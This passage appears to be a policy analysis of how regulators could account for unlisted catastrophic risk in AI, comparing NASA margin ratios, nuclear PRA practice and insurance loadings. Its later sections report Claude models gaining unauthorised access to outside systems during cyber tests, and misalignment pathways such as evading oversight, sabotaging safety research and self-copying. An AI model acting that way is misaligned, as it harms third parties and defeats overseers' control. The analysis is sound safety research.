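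The reserve has to cover unknown risks, which are missing from the analysis, and underappreciated risks, which are included with too low a probability. In *The Role of NASA Safety Thresholds and Goals in Achieving Adequate Safety*, Dezfuli, Everett and colleagues (2014) use "underappreciated" only for cases where people misunderstood the danger, not for dangers that nobody had yet analysed in detail.

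The margin ratio $M$ is the risk from unknown and underappreciated causes divided by the risk from known causes, so

$$P_T \approx (1 + M)\,P_K.$$

The ratio $M$ can be converted to the completeness factor $C$ and back, since $C = 1/(1+M)$. A factor of 0.3 corresponds to a ratio of about 2.3, and a factor of 0.2 to a ratio of 4.

### The Space Shuttle

Early estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle crew varied widely. In 1982 one contractor put it between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 per flight, using engineering judgement. A year later another contractor made more use of failure data and got about 1 in 35. NASA's own first probabilistic risk assessment, in 1995, covered only part of the vehicle and gave 1 in 131.

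In *Shuttle Risk Progression*, Hamlin (2011) took the detailed model that NASA had built after losing Columbia in 2003, adjusted it to match the Shuttle's design at earlier dates, and calculated the actual risk at those dates. The risk for the first flight, in 1981, was 1 in 12.

Benjamin and his co-authors then asked how much of this an analyst could have known at the time. They reran the comparison as if the Challenger and Columbia accidents had never happened, giving debris strikes and solid rocket motor failures the much lower probabilities that the model assigned them after all the repairs. Just before the 25th flight, on which Challenger broke up, the full risk was about 5 times the risk estimated without knowledge of the accidents, a margin ratio of 4. Before the 87th flight, it was about 3 times as high, a ratio of 2.

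Both numbers in this comparison come from one modern model, not from forecasts made in the 1980s. The model's 1 in 12 is about 3 times the better contractor's forecast from that decade and more than 800 times the most optimistic one. The ratio of 4 therefore describes what a thorough assessment would have missed, and a careless one could miss far more. Even for a thorough assessment the ratio may be too low, because both versions of the model omit any hazard that nobody had noticed by the end of the programme.

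### Rockets and reactors

The record for rockets is much larger. Benjamin and colleagues tabulated 19 launch systems that first flew between 1957 and 1998. Fifteen of them had flown at least five times, and 28% of those systems' first five launches failed (21 of 75). Over all 3,665 launches by the 19 systems, the failure rate was about 7%.

That fourfold gap is easy to mistake for a margin ratio of 3. Part of it reflects ordinary progress on problems that engineers already understood. In the three rocket families that the paper examines individually, the known risk itself fell by a factor of 1.6 to 2 as the system matured. Dividing 4 by that leaves an early total of 2 to 2.5 times the known risk, which is a margin ratio of only 1 to 1.5. (The true figure is probably a bit higher, because the 7% includes the early failures.)

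The three rocket families differ widely in how far their early risk exceeded the known risk. The Soviet Union developed Soyuz and its sister rocket Molniya in an extreme hurry, and their early risk was about 10 times the known risk. The American Atlas was built under moderate pressure, and its early risk was about 3 times the known risk. Delta began with almost no hidden risk. It was a reworking of Thor, which had failed in 5 of its first 10 launches, and the engineers had replaced the parts that proved unreliable.

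These rocket figures are weaker evidence about analysts than they look. Most of the programmes never had a PRA, so the "known" risk is inferred from the failure record rather than taken from an estimate written down beforehand. The early rates also depend on the method. The paper counts how many launches it took to reach ten failures (19 for Atlas, so 53%), and acknowledges that other analysts of the same data got significantly different rates.

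For nuclear power, the Reactor Safety Study put the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. By the end of 2012, the world's commercial reactors had run for 15,080 reactor-years and had three core melts, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima (counting Fukushima as one). That is about 1 in 5,000, or 4 times the prediction. The first two came within roughly 4,000 reactor-years, a rate of 1 in 2,000, so Benjamin and colleagues put the total risk at the time of the Reactor Safety Study at 4 to 10 times that study's estimate.

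The upper figure is doubtful, because a period chosen to end soon after an accident will always make accidents look frequent. Even the lower figure rests on only three accidents. A standard 95% confidence interval for that count runs from about 0.8 to 12 times the prediction, so the count alone doesn't rule out that the study was right. Also, the prediction was for American reactors, and two of the three accidents happened elsewhere.

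The causes are more informative than the rate. The paper classifies only Fukushima as coming from a known risk. Three Mile Island became a core melt mainly because the control room lacked adequate diagnostic equipment, which the study had not considered when it estimated the chance of losing emergency cooling. At Chernobyl, the operators took the kind of harmful actions that risk analyses of the time didn't cover. Counting only Fukushima, the record is one core melt in about 15,000 reactor-years, which is close to what the study predicted for the causes it listed.

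Other evidence shows similar multiples. Hydromechanical devices in one classic data set initially failed at up to 12 times their mature rate, and US Army systems at up to 6 times theirs. The paper halves both figures to allow for better technology. It also notes that four large NASA programmes cost between 3 and 4.6 times their original estimates, and suggests that over-optimism and schedule pressure may distort safety estimates in the same way. That is plausible, although an underestimated accident probability, unlike a cost overrun, isn't visible while it is happening.

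### From the record to a ratio

Benjamin and colleagues conclude that a ratio of 4 is typical for complex systems with little or no operating experience. In an earlier conference version with the same title, Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014) put it at "four or five times". The guidelines below match each ratio to the conditions in which the system was developed. The last column applies the ratios to the AI system with a listed risk of 2% a year.

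| Margin ratio | Conditions | Main evidence | Total if the listed risk is 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At least 125 uses of the same or an equivalent system, with signs that the risk has levelled off | Shuttle, Atlas, Delta and Soyuz/Molniya after 125 flights | 2% |
| About 1 | New system, mild time pressure at most, safety ahead of cost and schedule, inclusive management, no significantly new technology | Delta, first 75 flights | 4% |
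| About 2 | New technology, with either moderate time pressure and safety no higher a priority than cost, or significant time pressure but safety first and inclusive management | Atlas, first 75 flights; the Shuttle, if its later improvements had been in place from the start | 6% |
| About 4 | New technology, significant time pressure, cost or schedule at least as important as safety, a tendency to hierarchical management | Shuttle, first 75 flights; reactors | 10% |
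| Up to 9 | New technology, extreme time pressure, cost or schedule well ahead of safety, highly hierarchical management | Soyuz/Molniya, first 75 flights | Up to 20% |

In the table, "new technology" includes new combinations of existing technology and scaling a design beyond what its makers understand. For the ratios of 1, 2 and 4, it also includes tight coupling, where trouble in one part of a system spreads quickly to others.

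With the typical ratio of 4, the remainder is 8% and the total is about 10%, more than three times the regulator's limit of 3%. (Combining the 2% and the 8% through Everett and Dezfuli's gate for unknown causes gives 9.84%.) The system would pass only with a ratio below 0.5, and the only row that low is the one for systems with a long record of use. A regulator who accepts this approach has little need to decide whether the right ratio is 2 or 4, because the system fails with either.

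In NASA's version of the calculation, as Dezfuli and colleagues describe it, the agency would subtract the margin from the maximum tolerable risk and require the explicitly calculated risk to stay within the remainder. At a ratio of 4, a limit of 3% leaves 0.6% for the listed pathways. A developer whose calculated risk is above 0.6% can make the listed pathways safer, or justify a smaller margin by reducing hidden risk. The margin shrinks as operating experience with the system grows, but the limit also tightens, because NASA tolerates more risk on early flights than it would in the long run.

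The table looks more systematic than the evidence behind it. Most rows rest on one or two programmes. Time pressure, priorities and management style get worse together from row to row, so nobody can tell which of them matters. Delta's figures imply a ratio near 0, although it appears in the table as support for a ratio of 1. The Shuttle entry in the third row is a judgement about a programme that never existed. The guidelines are best read as orders of magnitude, and the paper describes them as not prescriptive.

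### Why a ratio and not a fixed amount

Hidden risk may not grow in proportion to known risk, and one could just as well add eight percentage points to the estimate for every new system. Benjamin and colleagues defend the ratio by pointing to what people do after accidents. After Columbia, NASA began photographing the Shuttle's surface in orbit to look for damage from foam. The photographs could also reveal damage from micrometeoroids, which had nothing to do with the accident. After Three Mile Island, the nuclear industry made control rooms easier to read, which helps operators in many kinds of emergency. If measures against known risks usually work this broadly, they will reduce unknown risks too, and the two will rise and fall together.

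The paper concedes that scaling by a fixed ratio fails when a safety measure is aimed narrowly at one scenario, which matters a lot for AI. If the developer trains its system to refuse one specific type of request and the listed risk drops from 2% to 1%, a ratio of 4 lowers the estimated total from 10% to 5%. But if the training did nothing about the unlisted capabilities, their risk is still 8% and the total is about 9%, so the ratio overstates the reduction by four percentage points. Better access controls or closer monitoring of all use would be more likely to reduce the total in proportion to the listed risk.

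A fixed ratio also raises the estimated total when analysts identify a risk that was already part of the remainder. Suppose they find a pathway worth half a percentage point. The actual risk hasn't changed, but the listed risk rises from 2% to 2.5% and the estimated total from 10% to 12.5%. A developer could therefore get a lower estimate by searching less thoroughly. Analysts could correct for this by reducing the ratio whenever the list improves, but they would then have to judge how complete the list has become, which the historical record doesn't show.

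### How insurers load for events not in data

Insurers are legally required to deal with a similar gap. Under Solvency II, the European Union's rules for insurance companies, they must set aside money for claims based on the probability-weighted average of all future payments, including payments for events that have never happened. Actuaries call these "events not in data". Asbestos is the standard past example. *Solvency II Technical Provisions for General Insurers* (Dreksler, Allen and colleagues, 2015) reproduces guidance from the Lloyd's of London insurance market that lists nanotechnology and a tsunami in Florida as possible future examples.

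One approach in that guidance closely resembles NASA's. An insurer looks back over 30 or 40 years, counts the claims of a kind nobody had foreseen, and works out what they cost relative to its reserves. Lloyd's recognized that past events may be a poor guide to future ones, and encouraged a different method, which adjusts for the part of the distribution missing from the data.

Krvavych (2015), in *Binary Events Loading for Solvency II Technical Provisions*, derives the formula. Assume that the true cost of claims follows a lognormal distribution, a lopsided curve with a long tail of expensive outcomes, and that the company's data cover only the cheapest fraction $p$ of it. If the data include events up to the 1-in-50-year level, $p$ is 0.98. The average calculated from the data is then too low, because it leaves out the tail. The loading is the percentage needed to bring it up to the true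 average:

$$\text{loading} \approx \frac{p}{\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \sqrt{\ln(1+v^2)}\right)} - 1.$$

Here $v$ is the standard deviation of the observed costs divided by their mean, $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. For $p = 0.98$ and $v = 0.185$, the values Krvavych uses, the square root is 0.183 and $\Phi^{-1}(0.98)$ is 2.054, so the denominator is $\Phi(1.870)$, or 0.9693. Dividing 0.98 by 0.9693 gives a loading of 1.1%, and a correction for the approximation raises it to 1.2%. An insurer with 100 million pounds of reserves would add about 1.2 million pounds.

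The same loading would raise the AI system's risk from 2% to 2.02%, and the regulator would approve the system. Even the most uncertain case in Krvavych's table of corrections, where the data reach only the 1-in-20-year level and the variation is 50%, gives a loading of about 11%, which would raise the risk to 2.2%. NASA's typical ratio is equivalent to a loading of 400%.

The two differ so much because they rest on different assumptions about what is missing. The insurers' formula treats unseen events as extreme values from a distribution whose shape can be estimated from past events. That may be reasonable for a storm bigger than any on record, but a new type of claim, as asbestos once was, or a new type of AI capability may not fit that distribution. There is also no yearly series of AI catastrophes from which to estimate $v$. The formula is therefore a poor model for the remainder, but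 it is useful as a warning that "learn from the record" can mean a loading of 1% or of 400%.

Actuaries acknowledge that the method involves more judgement than it appears to. They have to decide how much of the distribution the data leave out, and Dreksler and colleagues say there is usually very little evidence for that choice. Dreksler and colleagues know of no reliable benchmarks for the size of the loading, partly because companies differ in how much they have already allowed for. The loading can also be negative, they say, since unforeseen events include court rulings in the insurer's favour. NASA's table has no negative entries, but an AI risk model that ignores most of what defenders might do could well need a negative adjustment.

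The UK's insurance supervisor, the Prudential Regulation Authority, states in *Technical provisions* (2016) that "a simple percentage uplift without justification is not an adequate method". Multiplying every AI risk estimate by five would break that rule unless someone showed that the record behind the multiple applies to AI.

### Does the record apply to AI?

NASA's table can reasonably be applied to AI, because the conditions in it are not specific to rockets. They are new technology, haste, competing priorities and designs that their makers no longer fully understand. A company racing to release a much more capable AI system fits the fourth row fairly well, and perhaps even the fifth. Williams, Ross and Nieberding found similar evidence in *A Prognostic Launch Vehicle Probability of Failure Assessment Methodology for Conceptual Systems*, which reviewed more than 50 failures of rockets,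 spacecraft and other large systems. The failures came mostly from human mistakes, such as skimping on tests of the whole system, rather than from faulty hardware, and the root causes were similar across all types of system. If hidden risk comes mainly from how organisations behave, some of it should carry over to a different technology.

Williams and colleagues also tried predicting failures directly from these human causes. For the Titan IV rocket with a Centaur upper stage, their method gave a failure probability of 4.46%, and the actual rate was 6.67%. That estimate was much more accurate than the early Shuttle estimates, but it is a single case, and the scores for individual causes were very inaccurate.

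The first problem is the starting figure of 2%. Benjamin and colleagues say that their ratios do not apply to a limited-scope PRA, or to any method that knowingly neglects potentially important sources of risk. The known risk has to be in line with results for similar systems that have both long experience and full assessments. No AI risk model comes close to meeting these conditions. SaferAI's team modelled nine cyber scenarios and knowingly set the leak term to zero, and Anterola and colleagues gave no figure for biological weapons. Suppose that pathways which analysts know about but haven't modelled add another 1% a year (an invented figure). A full assessment would then start from 3%, and a ratio of 4 would give a total of 15% instead of 10%. If the 2% is too high, as it may be when a model assumes no working safeguards, then the 10% is too high as well.

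A more basic mismatch is that the Shuttle's ratio of 4 mostly corrects the probabilities of identified risks, and is weak evidence about risks nobody had identified. Both Shuttle accidents came from known risks that engineers had underestimated, largely because earlier flights had gone well. They knew before Challenger that the rubber O-rings sealing the rocket joints could fail in the cold, and before Columbia that foam from the fuel tank could damage the orbiter. Benjamin and colleagues think earlier rockets and extensive testing had already exposed most of the risks that had been unknown.

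In the regulator's example, the 2% is correct for the pathways it covers, so that correction would be zero, and the 8% can't all be unlisted risk. The reactor accidents are better evidence for the unlisted risk. Two had causes outside the Reactor Safety Study and one had a cause inside it, which suggests that the unlisted risk is twice the listed risk, for a total of 6%. That still exceeds the limit, but it depends on how one classifies three accidents. The history of surprises in AI would be a more natural source for the ratio, if one can be estimated from it.

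Most of the data come from spaceflight, as Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge, and a launch is an unusually clear test because everyone can see within minutes whether the rocket reached orbit. A dangerous AI capability, however, can go unnoticed in a system that appears to work perfectly, and people may use the system for millions of tasks without attempting the one that would expose it.

### Whether the hidden risk declines with use

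The most encouraging finding in the record is that hidden risk declines. For the Shuttle and all three rocket families, Benjamin and colleagues fit the total risk with an exponential curve,

$$P(n) = P(0)\,e^{-0.018n},$$

where $n$ is the number of flights. The risk halves about every 40 flights, and after 125 it is down to roughly a tenth of its starting value. They explain the common rate by a common policy. In every programme, engineers removed each hidden fault as soon as it showed itself.

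Hamlin's reconstruction shows how much depends on that policy. The Shuttle's risk fell in steps, and it hardly improved over the first 25 flights because nobody had dealt with its main causes. The redesign after Challenger cut the risk by about 40%. Later, when NASA stopped using Freon to apply the tank's foam, to comply with a workplace-safety directive, more debris struck the orbiter and the total risk rose by about 80%. A smooth curve through these steps summarizes the 135 flights reasonably well, but it doesn't reliably show how much another 20 uneventful flights would reduce the risk.

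An AI developer can't wait for a catastrophe to reveal each fault, so any decline in risk would have to come from fixing faults that smaller incidents reveal. That works if the dangerous capability first appears in a mild form, someone notices, and the developer removes the cause instead of blocking the request that exposed it. The Shuttle programme had such warnings about its O-rings and foam, but was reassured when flights survived them. AI systems also change more than a rocket does between flights. Users connect them to new tools and data, which could raise the risk much as the new way of applying foam did.

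It is also unclear what would count as a flight for an AI system. The first row of the table requires 125 uses of the same or an equivalent system. A popular AI system reaches that number within seconds of its release if each conversation is a use, but no system has come close if a use is a full year in service or a generation of models. A developer who wants credit for experience would need to show which kind of use reveals hidden faults, and that the system being assessed is similar enough to the one people have been using.

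## The case for leaving the remainder unquantified and guarding against it

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which published the Reactor Safety Study, puts no probability on the unknown causes that a PRA leaves out. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) explains the NRC's approach when plant owners use a PRA to support a request, such as one to change a plant's design or inspect equipment less often. It divides uncertainty about a risk model into parameter, model and completeness uncertainty.

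Parameter uncertainty is uncertainty about the value of an input, such as how often a pump fails to start. Analysts give each input a probability distribution, run the distributions through the model, and usually compare the mean result with the regulator's guideline. They have to take care when they estimate several inputs from the same data, because an error in the data then affects all of them. For example, suppose two stages of a cyberattack each have an expected success probability of 30%, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points (invented figures). If the errors in the two estimates are independent, the expected probability that both stages succeed is 0.3², or 9%. If both estimates come from one benchmark and are always wrong by the same amount, it is 0.3² + 0.15², or about 11%. AI risk models take many of their inputs from one or two benchmarks, so they need this correction.

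Model uncertainty arises when experts disagree on which of several reasonable ways to represent something is best. Reactor engineers have had this problem with the seals on coolant pumps, which may fail in different ways when they lose cooling. Analysts normally choose one representation and check whether another would change the decision. The disagreement in SaferAI's malware pilot over whether hacking puzzles reveal much about real malware work is also a model uncertainty.

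Completeness uncertainty concerns risks that the model doesn't contain. Some are left out deliberately. An owner may not have modelled earthquakes or accidents during shutdown, and there is no agreed method for including the effects of ageing equipment or bad management. Others are missing because nobody has recognised them. The NRC expects owners to analyse the omissions they know about, but relies on other protections against the rest.

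### Omissions that analysts know about

A nuclear plant owner whose probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) omits something relevant can add it to the model, show that it is too small to matter, or narrow the request so that the gap becomes irrelevant. For example, an owner who wants to change a rule that applies only while the reactor is running doesn't need to model accidents during shutdown.

Engineers call it "screening" when they show that an omission is too small to matter. Sometimes this takes no arithmetic, as with an avalanche hitting an industrial plant in the middle of a desert. Otherwise analysts compare a deliberately pessimistic estimate with a cut-off. They can leave out an event that could start an accident if it happens less than once in 100 million years on average. They can leave out a hazard if it is at least 100 times rarer than one already in the model and its consequences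 would be no worse.

Small omissions can add up, so Drouin and colleagues also want analysts to consider the combined risk of everything they screen out. In one of their examples, the areas of a plant that analysts leave out of a fire model should together contribute less than 5% of the total fire risk. AI modellers would need a similar rule. SaferAI's team modelled nine cyber scenarios out of 560 possible combinations. Suppose each of the other 551 had a 0.002% chance per year of causing a catastrophe. Each would look negligible, at a thousandth of the 2% listed risk in the regulator's example, but together they would come to about 1.1%, more than the 1.02% the regulator can tolerate.

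Analysts can calculate an upper limit for omissions too large to ignore. A bounding analysis, in the NRC's sense, must be pessimistic about both the outcome and its likelihood. If a step depends on a human operator, for instance, the analyst assumes the operator always gets it wrong. Drouin and colleagues distinguish this from a conservative analysis, which would use a high error rate but not 100%.

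Bounding could work quite well for known AI capabilities that have no benchmark, such as social engineering. Suppose every pathway in the regulator's example runs through the gate for getting into a network, which has a probability of 0.44 when phishing is set at 0.3 and a software flaw at 0.2. Without a good test of social engineering, the 0.3 is doubtful, so a bounding analysis would set it to 1. Entry is then certain, and the listed risk rises from 2% to 2%/0.44, or about 4.5%, which is over the 3% limit. That bound is probably far too pessimistic, but the analyst can also work backwards from the limit. The listed risk stays below 3% as long as phishing succeeds less than about 57% of the time, which researchers can check with experiments.

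The method is weaker when experts don't know what the worst case is. Drouin and colleagues count an outcome as credible if relevant experts could believe it and it has a sound technical basis. If specialists wrongly dismiss some AI capability as far-fetched, it will fall outside the bound. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that anyone can confidently bound the risk of losing control of AI even over months, because nobody knows whether AI systems that help to build their successors will suddenly make them much more powerful. The most pessimistic assumption would give many of these scenarios a probability of 1, and the regulator would learn nothing from it.

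### Protections that don't depend on knowing the cause

Drouin and colleagues say that no analysis can address a way of failing that nobody has recognised. The NRC relies on three of its five principles for risk-informed decisions to deal with such failures:

- **Defence in depth** means having several layers of protection, so that no single failure is enough to cause a disaster.
- **Safety margins** mean building things to withstand more than anyone expects them to face.
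- **Performance monitoring** means watching how a change works out in practice. Drouin and colleagues pair it with feedback and corrective action, so that owners fix whatever the monitoring reveals.

The other two principles are that the plant must meet existing regulations and that the calculated effect on risk must be acceptable. The PRA result is therefore only part of the decision, and a plant that meets the guideline on calculated risk can still fail for lack of defence in depth.

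Three Mile Island is good evidence that a safeguard can work without its designers having to predict the particular accident. The Reactor Safety Study had missed the accident's main cause, but the containment building kept nearly all the radioactive material inside. Fukushima shows the weakness of this approach, because a single tsunami knocked out both the emergency generators and much of the equipment meant to help if they failed.

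Two independent layers that each stop 90% of accidents together let through 1%. If a shared failure disables both layers at once in 5% of cases, about 6% of accidents get through. Adding a third layer would barely help if the same failure disabled that one too.

The claim that analysis can't deal with unrecognised failures is also a little too strong. Analysts can't describe the mechanism, but they can sometimes estimate how often such failures happen, either from the record of core melts or with Everett and Dezfuli's gate for unknown causes. The NRC's position is easier to defend as a policy. Reactors have decades of operating experience and many older safety rules, which PRA was meant to complement, so the regulator can reasonably leave the remainder out of the calculation. An AI regulator that copied only the calculation would lack that experience and those rules, which are most of what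 makes the nuclear approach reasonable.

### Unlisted capabilities in AI rules and company reports

Several provisions in the European Union's code of practice resemble the NRC's. The safety chapter, published in July 2025, names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also follow a structured process to identify other systemic risks their model might pose. Their evaluations must include open-ended testing, in which testers look for unexpected behaviour instead of working through a fixed set of tasks.

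The code also requires developers to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin should reflect the limits of the assessment, including the possibility that testers failed to bring out everything the model can do. The code doesn't set a size for the margin, and developers may express their risk estimates in words. After release, they must keep monitoring the model and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. California's SB 53 also requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state.

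Staged release, one of the possible safeguards the code lists, does for AI roughly what narrowing the request does for a nuclear plant. A developer might first give a system only to vetted users, or withhold tools that let it act on the internet. That limits what can go wrong, including in ways nobody has thought of, and gives monitoring time to work. The benefit is smaller if a dangerous capability only shows up under wider use, because nobody will see it until the developer lifts the restriction.

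Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has recently had mixed results with monitoring. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It then discovered that the search had missed some transcripts, and in August it found the fourth incident, which dated from January.

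Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This is a good example of corrective action, and few industries could search their records so thoroughly. But it took around seven months to find the fourth incident, and several protections were missing at the same time. The tests were meant to be cut off from the internet but were not, and the models ran without the cyber safeguards on Anthropic's released products, as is standard in cybersecurity tests. All four incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner.

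A serious difficulty with applying defence in depth to AI is that the unlisted capability may be the ability to get past the defences, a problem that doesn't arise with a faulty valve in a nuclear plant. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) treats this problem as central to its discussion of misalignment, meaning AI that acts against its developers' intentions. The main argument starts from the claim that the company's models probably lack strong "covert capabilities", which would let them deliberately undermine the methods Anthropic uses to oversee them. Much of the rest of the argument depends on this claim, because finding no misalignment is reassuring only if those methods would have detected it. Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that these capabilities might be stronger than it believes, and that relevant capabilities might change suddenly as models get larger.

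The report also contains something very close to Kaplan and Garrick's "other" entry. Anthropic describes eight pathways by which a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe, such as sabotaging safety research, copying itself to outside computers or interfering with government decisions. It treats harm through any other pathway as a separate term, which it judges to be low. Anthropic essentially argues that it thought hard about what could go wrong and found only these pathways. This argument takes up about two pages, compared with about nine for the argument about covert capabilities. Including a term for the remainder is better than omitting it, but a careful search that found no other pathways is reassuring only to the extent that it was likely to find them if they existed.

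Companies also have more freedom than nuclear plants to change their own protections. The AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin has criticised Anthropic for dropping, in the third version of its safety policy, a unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk. He also objected that a separate compliance framework has no binding provisions on how the company uses models internally. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended both changes as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility is useful when the dangers are poorly understood, but a regulator that accepts protections instead of a numerical risk estimate needs to know that the company will keep them.

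### METR's judgement of the risk in words

An outside review of Anthropic's misalignment argument is an example of judging a remainder without a number. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on the company's safeguards and alignment training.

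METR's reviewers were much less satisfied with the argument. They thought the report fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment, and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly light and used only the internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto the review's publication but made no redactions, and METR didn't change any conclusions in response to Anthropic's comments.

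It is consistent to agree with a conclusion and distrust the methods behind it, and a small calculation shows how. Suppose a reviewer starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that the risk is high. If the risk is low, the company's methods will report "low" 95% of the time. If the risk is high, an insensitive method might still report "low" 60% of the time. After seeing a report of "low", the reviewer's probability that the risk is high should be

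$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.6}{0.2 \times 0.6 + 0.8 \times 0.95} \approx 0.14.$$

The probability has fallen only from 20% to 14%. With a method that wrongly gives a "low" result just 10% of the time, it would fall to about 3%. These figures are all invented, but they show why the methods' sensitivity matters so much. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and its main disagreement was about how sensitive the company's alignment assessment was.

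The argument from limited capabilities depends on someone having tested the dangerous ones, which is in doubt for capabilities outside the list. The argument still has some force, because a catastrophe would probably require many skills at once, and a model that is clearly bad at one of them may fail whatever else it can do. But it weakens as models improve. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a personal blog, notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research have saturated, meaning that models now do too well on them for the scores to be very informative.

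METR has also reviewed Anthropic's arguments about automated research, which concern the danger that AI could speed up its own development faster than people can manage. In *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR did not think the February 2026 report adequately supported Anthropic's conclusion that this risk was very low. METR also noted that the report omitted the possibility that AI might greatly accelerate research before it could automate all of it. Anthropic's own process had missed this omission, and an outside reviewer costs less than most other protections.

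In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models the company had in mid-July was low. But the two disagreed about whether those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR thought it plausible that they had.

A regulator with a limit of 3% would find these judgements hard to use. "Low" could mean 0.1% a year or 5% a year, and the reviewers might not all mean the same thing by it. Between the two editions of its report, Anthropic raised its own rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". That change suggests the risk has risen, but nobody can tell from it whether the risk has doubled or gone up tenfold.

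A judgement in words is also hard to check when the evidence is secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other AI developers. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that outside evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions and judge which evaluators are good. Publishing the evidence seems at least as important for a judgement in words as for a number, since a reader can test how a number changes when its inputs do.

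### How the choice of method decides the outcome

All the methods in the regulator's example start from the same listed risk of 2% a year, but only some of them put the system within the 3% limit. The last column of the table shows the highest listed risk at which the system would pass under each method.

| Treatment of the remainder | Total | Decision | Listed risk at which the total reaches 3% |
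|---|---|---|---|
| Left out of the calculation | 2% | Approve | 3% |
| Model-error term | 2.8% | Approve | 2.2% |
| Experts' judgement of the total | 5% | Refuse | None: the remainder alone is 3.06% |
| Margin ratio of 4 | 10% | Refuse | 0.6% |

Better estimates of the listed pathways wouldn't settle this disagreement. Even if the 2% were exactly right, the total could still be 2.8% or 10%.

People who want an explicit number argue that leaving out the remainder sets it to zero. This is a fair criticism of anyone who only compares the 2% with the limit. It is less fair to the NRC, which considers the calculated risk alongside other requirements and never claims that the calculation is complete. But a regulator who takes the NRC's approach should be clear that the 3% limit then applies only to the listed risk, so the regulator can't tell the public that the chance of a catastrophe is below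 3%.

Leaving the remainder unquantified also makes the outcome depend on who has the burden of proof. Neither the developer nor the regulator can show whether the total is above or below 3%, so the regulator refuses the system if the developer has to prove that the total is below, and the system goes ahead if the regulator has to prove that it is above. Legislators may have good reasons to prefer one rule, such as how much harm a delay would do, but they should choose it openly.

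Opponents of quantifying the remainder worry about false precision. The figure of 3.06% looks like a measurement, but it comes from removing 2% from a total of 5%, which was a round guess. Once the figure is in a report, readers may forget where it came from, and the regulator may stop asking for protections because the total looks acceptable. Giving a range for the total, such as 2.5% to 10%, helps because a range is harder to mistake for a measurement.

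The more serious worry is that developers will choose the number that lets them pass. In the model-error calculation, raising the assumed yearly risk under an unsound model from 10% to 12% would bring the total to exactly 3%, so the system would no longer be below the limit. Nobody can tell from the evidence whether 10% or 12% is right, so a developer who wanted approval would have an incentive to argue for 10%.

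This is a strong objection to letting developers choose the figure, but a much weaker one to having a figure at all. A regulator could ask independent experts for their judgement before they see the listed risk, and publish their reasons. It could also fix the method in advance for all developers. Judgements in words are open to the same pressure, and its effect is harder to notice, because a company can move from "very low" to "low" without crossing any threshold it has set. The listed 2% is also open to this pressure, since it depends on the developer's choice of scenarios and benchmarks.

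A number also shows how much the protections would have to achieve. If the remainder is 3.06%, extra protections would have to prevent about two thirds of the unlisted catastrophes to reduce it to 1.02%. If it is 8%, as the margin ratio implies, they would have to prevent about 87%. No one can currently demonstrate either reduction for AI, but the second would be much harder to achieve. These calculations should count only new protections, because the reactors and rockets behind the margin ratio already had several layers of defence, and their accident records reflect the risk that remained.

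On balance, it seems better to write down a rough range for the remainder and also to guard against it. If the range straddles the limit, it should not be the sole basis for approval, and the regulator could allow a more restricted release that the developer could expand as evidence came in. If the whole range is above the limit, the regulator should refuse the system or require changes, even though the figures are rough.

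### A stricter limit on the listed risk

A regulator can avoid estimating the remainder for each system by setting a stricter limit on the listed risk, which developers can calculate. To keep the total below 3%, it might require a listed risk below 1%, which leaves room for a remainder of about 2.02%. The system in the example would then fail. This approach is simple and applies equally to every developer, and officials can argue about the allowance before any company has a product waiting for approval.

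It still requires a judgement about the size of the remainder, however. The table's last column shows that the right limit could be 2.2% or 0.6%, depending on the method, and on the experts' figures no limit would be strict enough. Choosing 1% means assuming that the remainder is unlikely to exceed about 2%. The allowance would also be the same for a small update to a familiar system as for a new system with far greater abilities, unless the regulator set different limits. The regulator would then need a way to decide which systems are likely to have more hidden capabilities.

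A stricter limit also gives developers a stronger reason to keep their lists short. A company with a listed risk of 1.4% could get below 1% by making its system safer, or by leaving out a pathway that adds half a percentage point. The regulator could discourage this by specifying a minimum set of pathways that every developer must model. It could also raise the limit when a developer discovers a new pathway, so a company that finds an extra half a percentage point of risk would face a limit of 1.5% instead of 1%. That adjustment is fair only if the original allowance already covered the new pathway. If the remainder turns out to have been larger than anyone had assumed, the limit should stay where it is.

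## The case that a catch-all has no assessable probability

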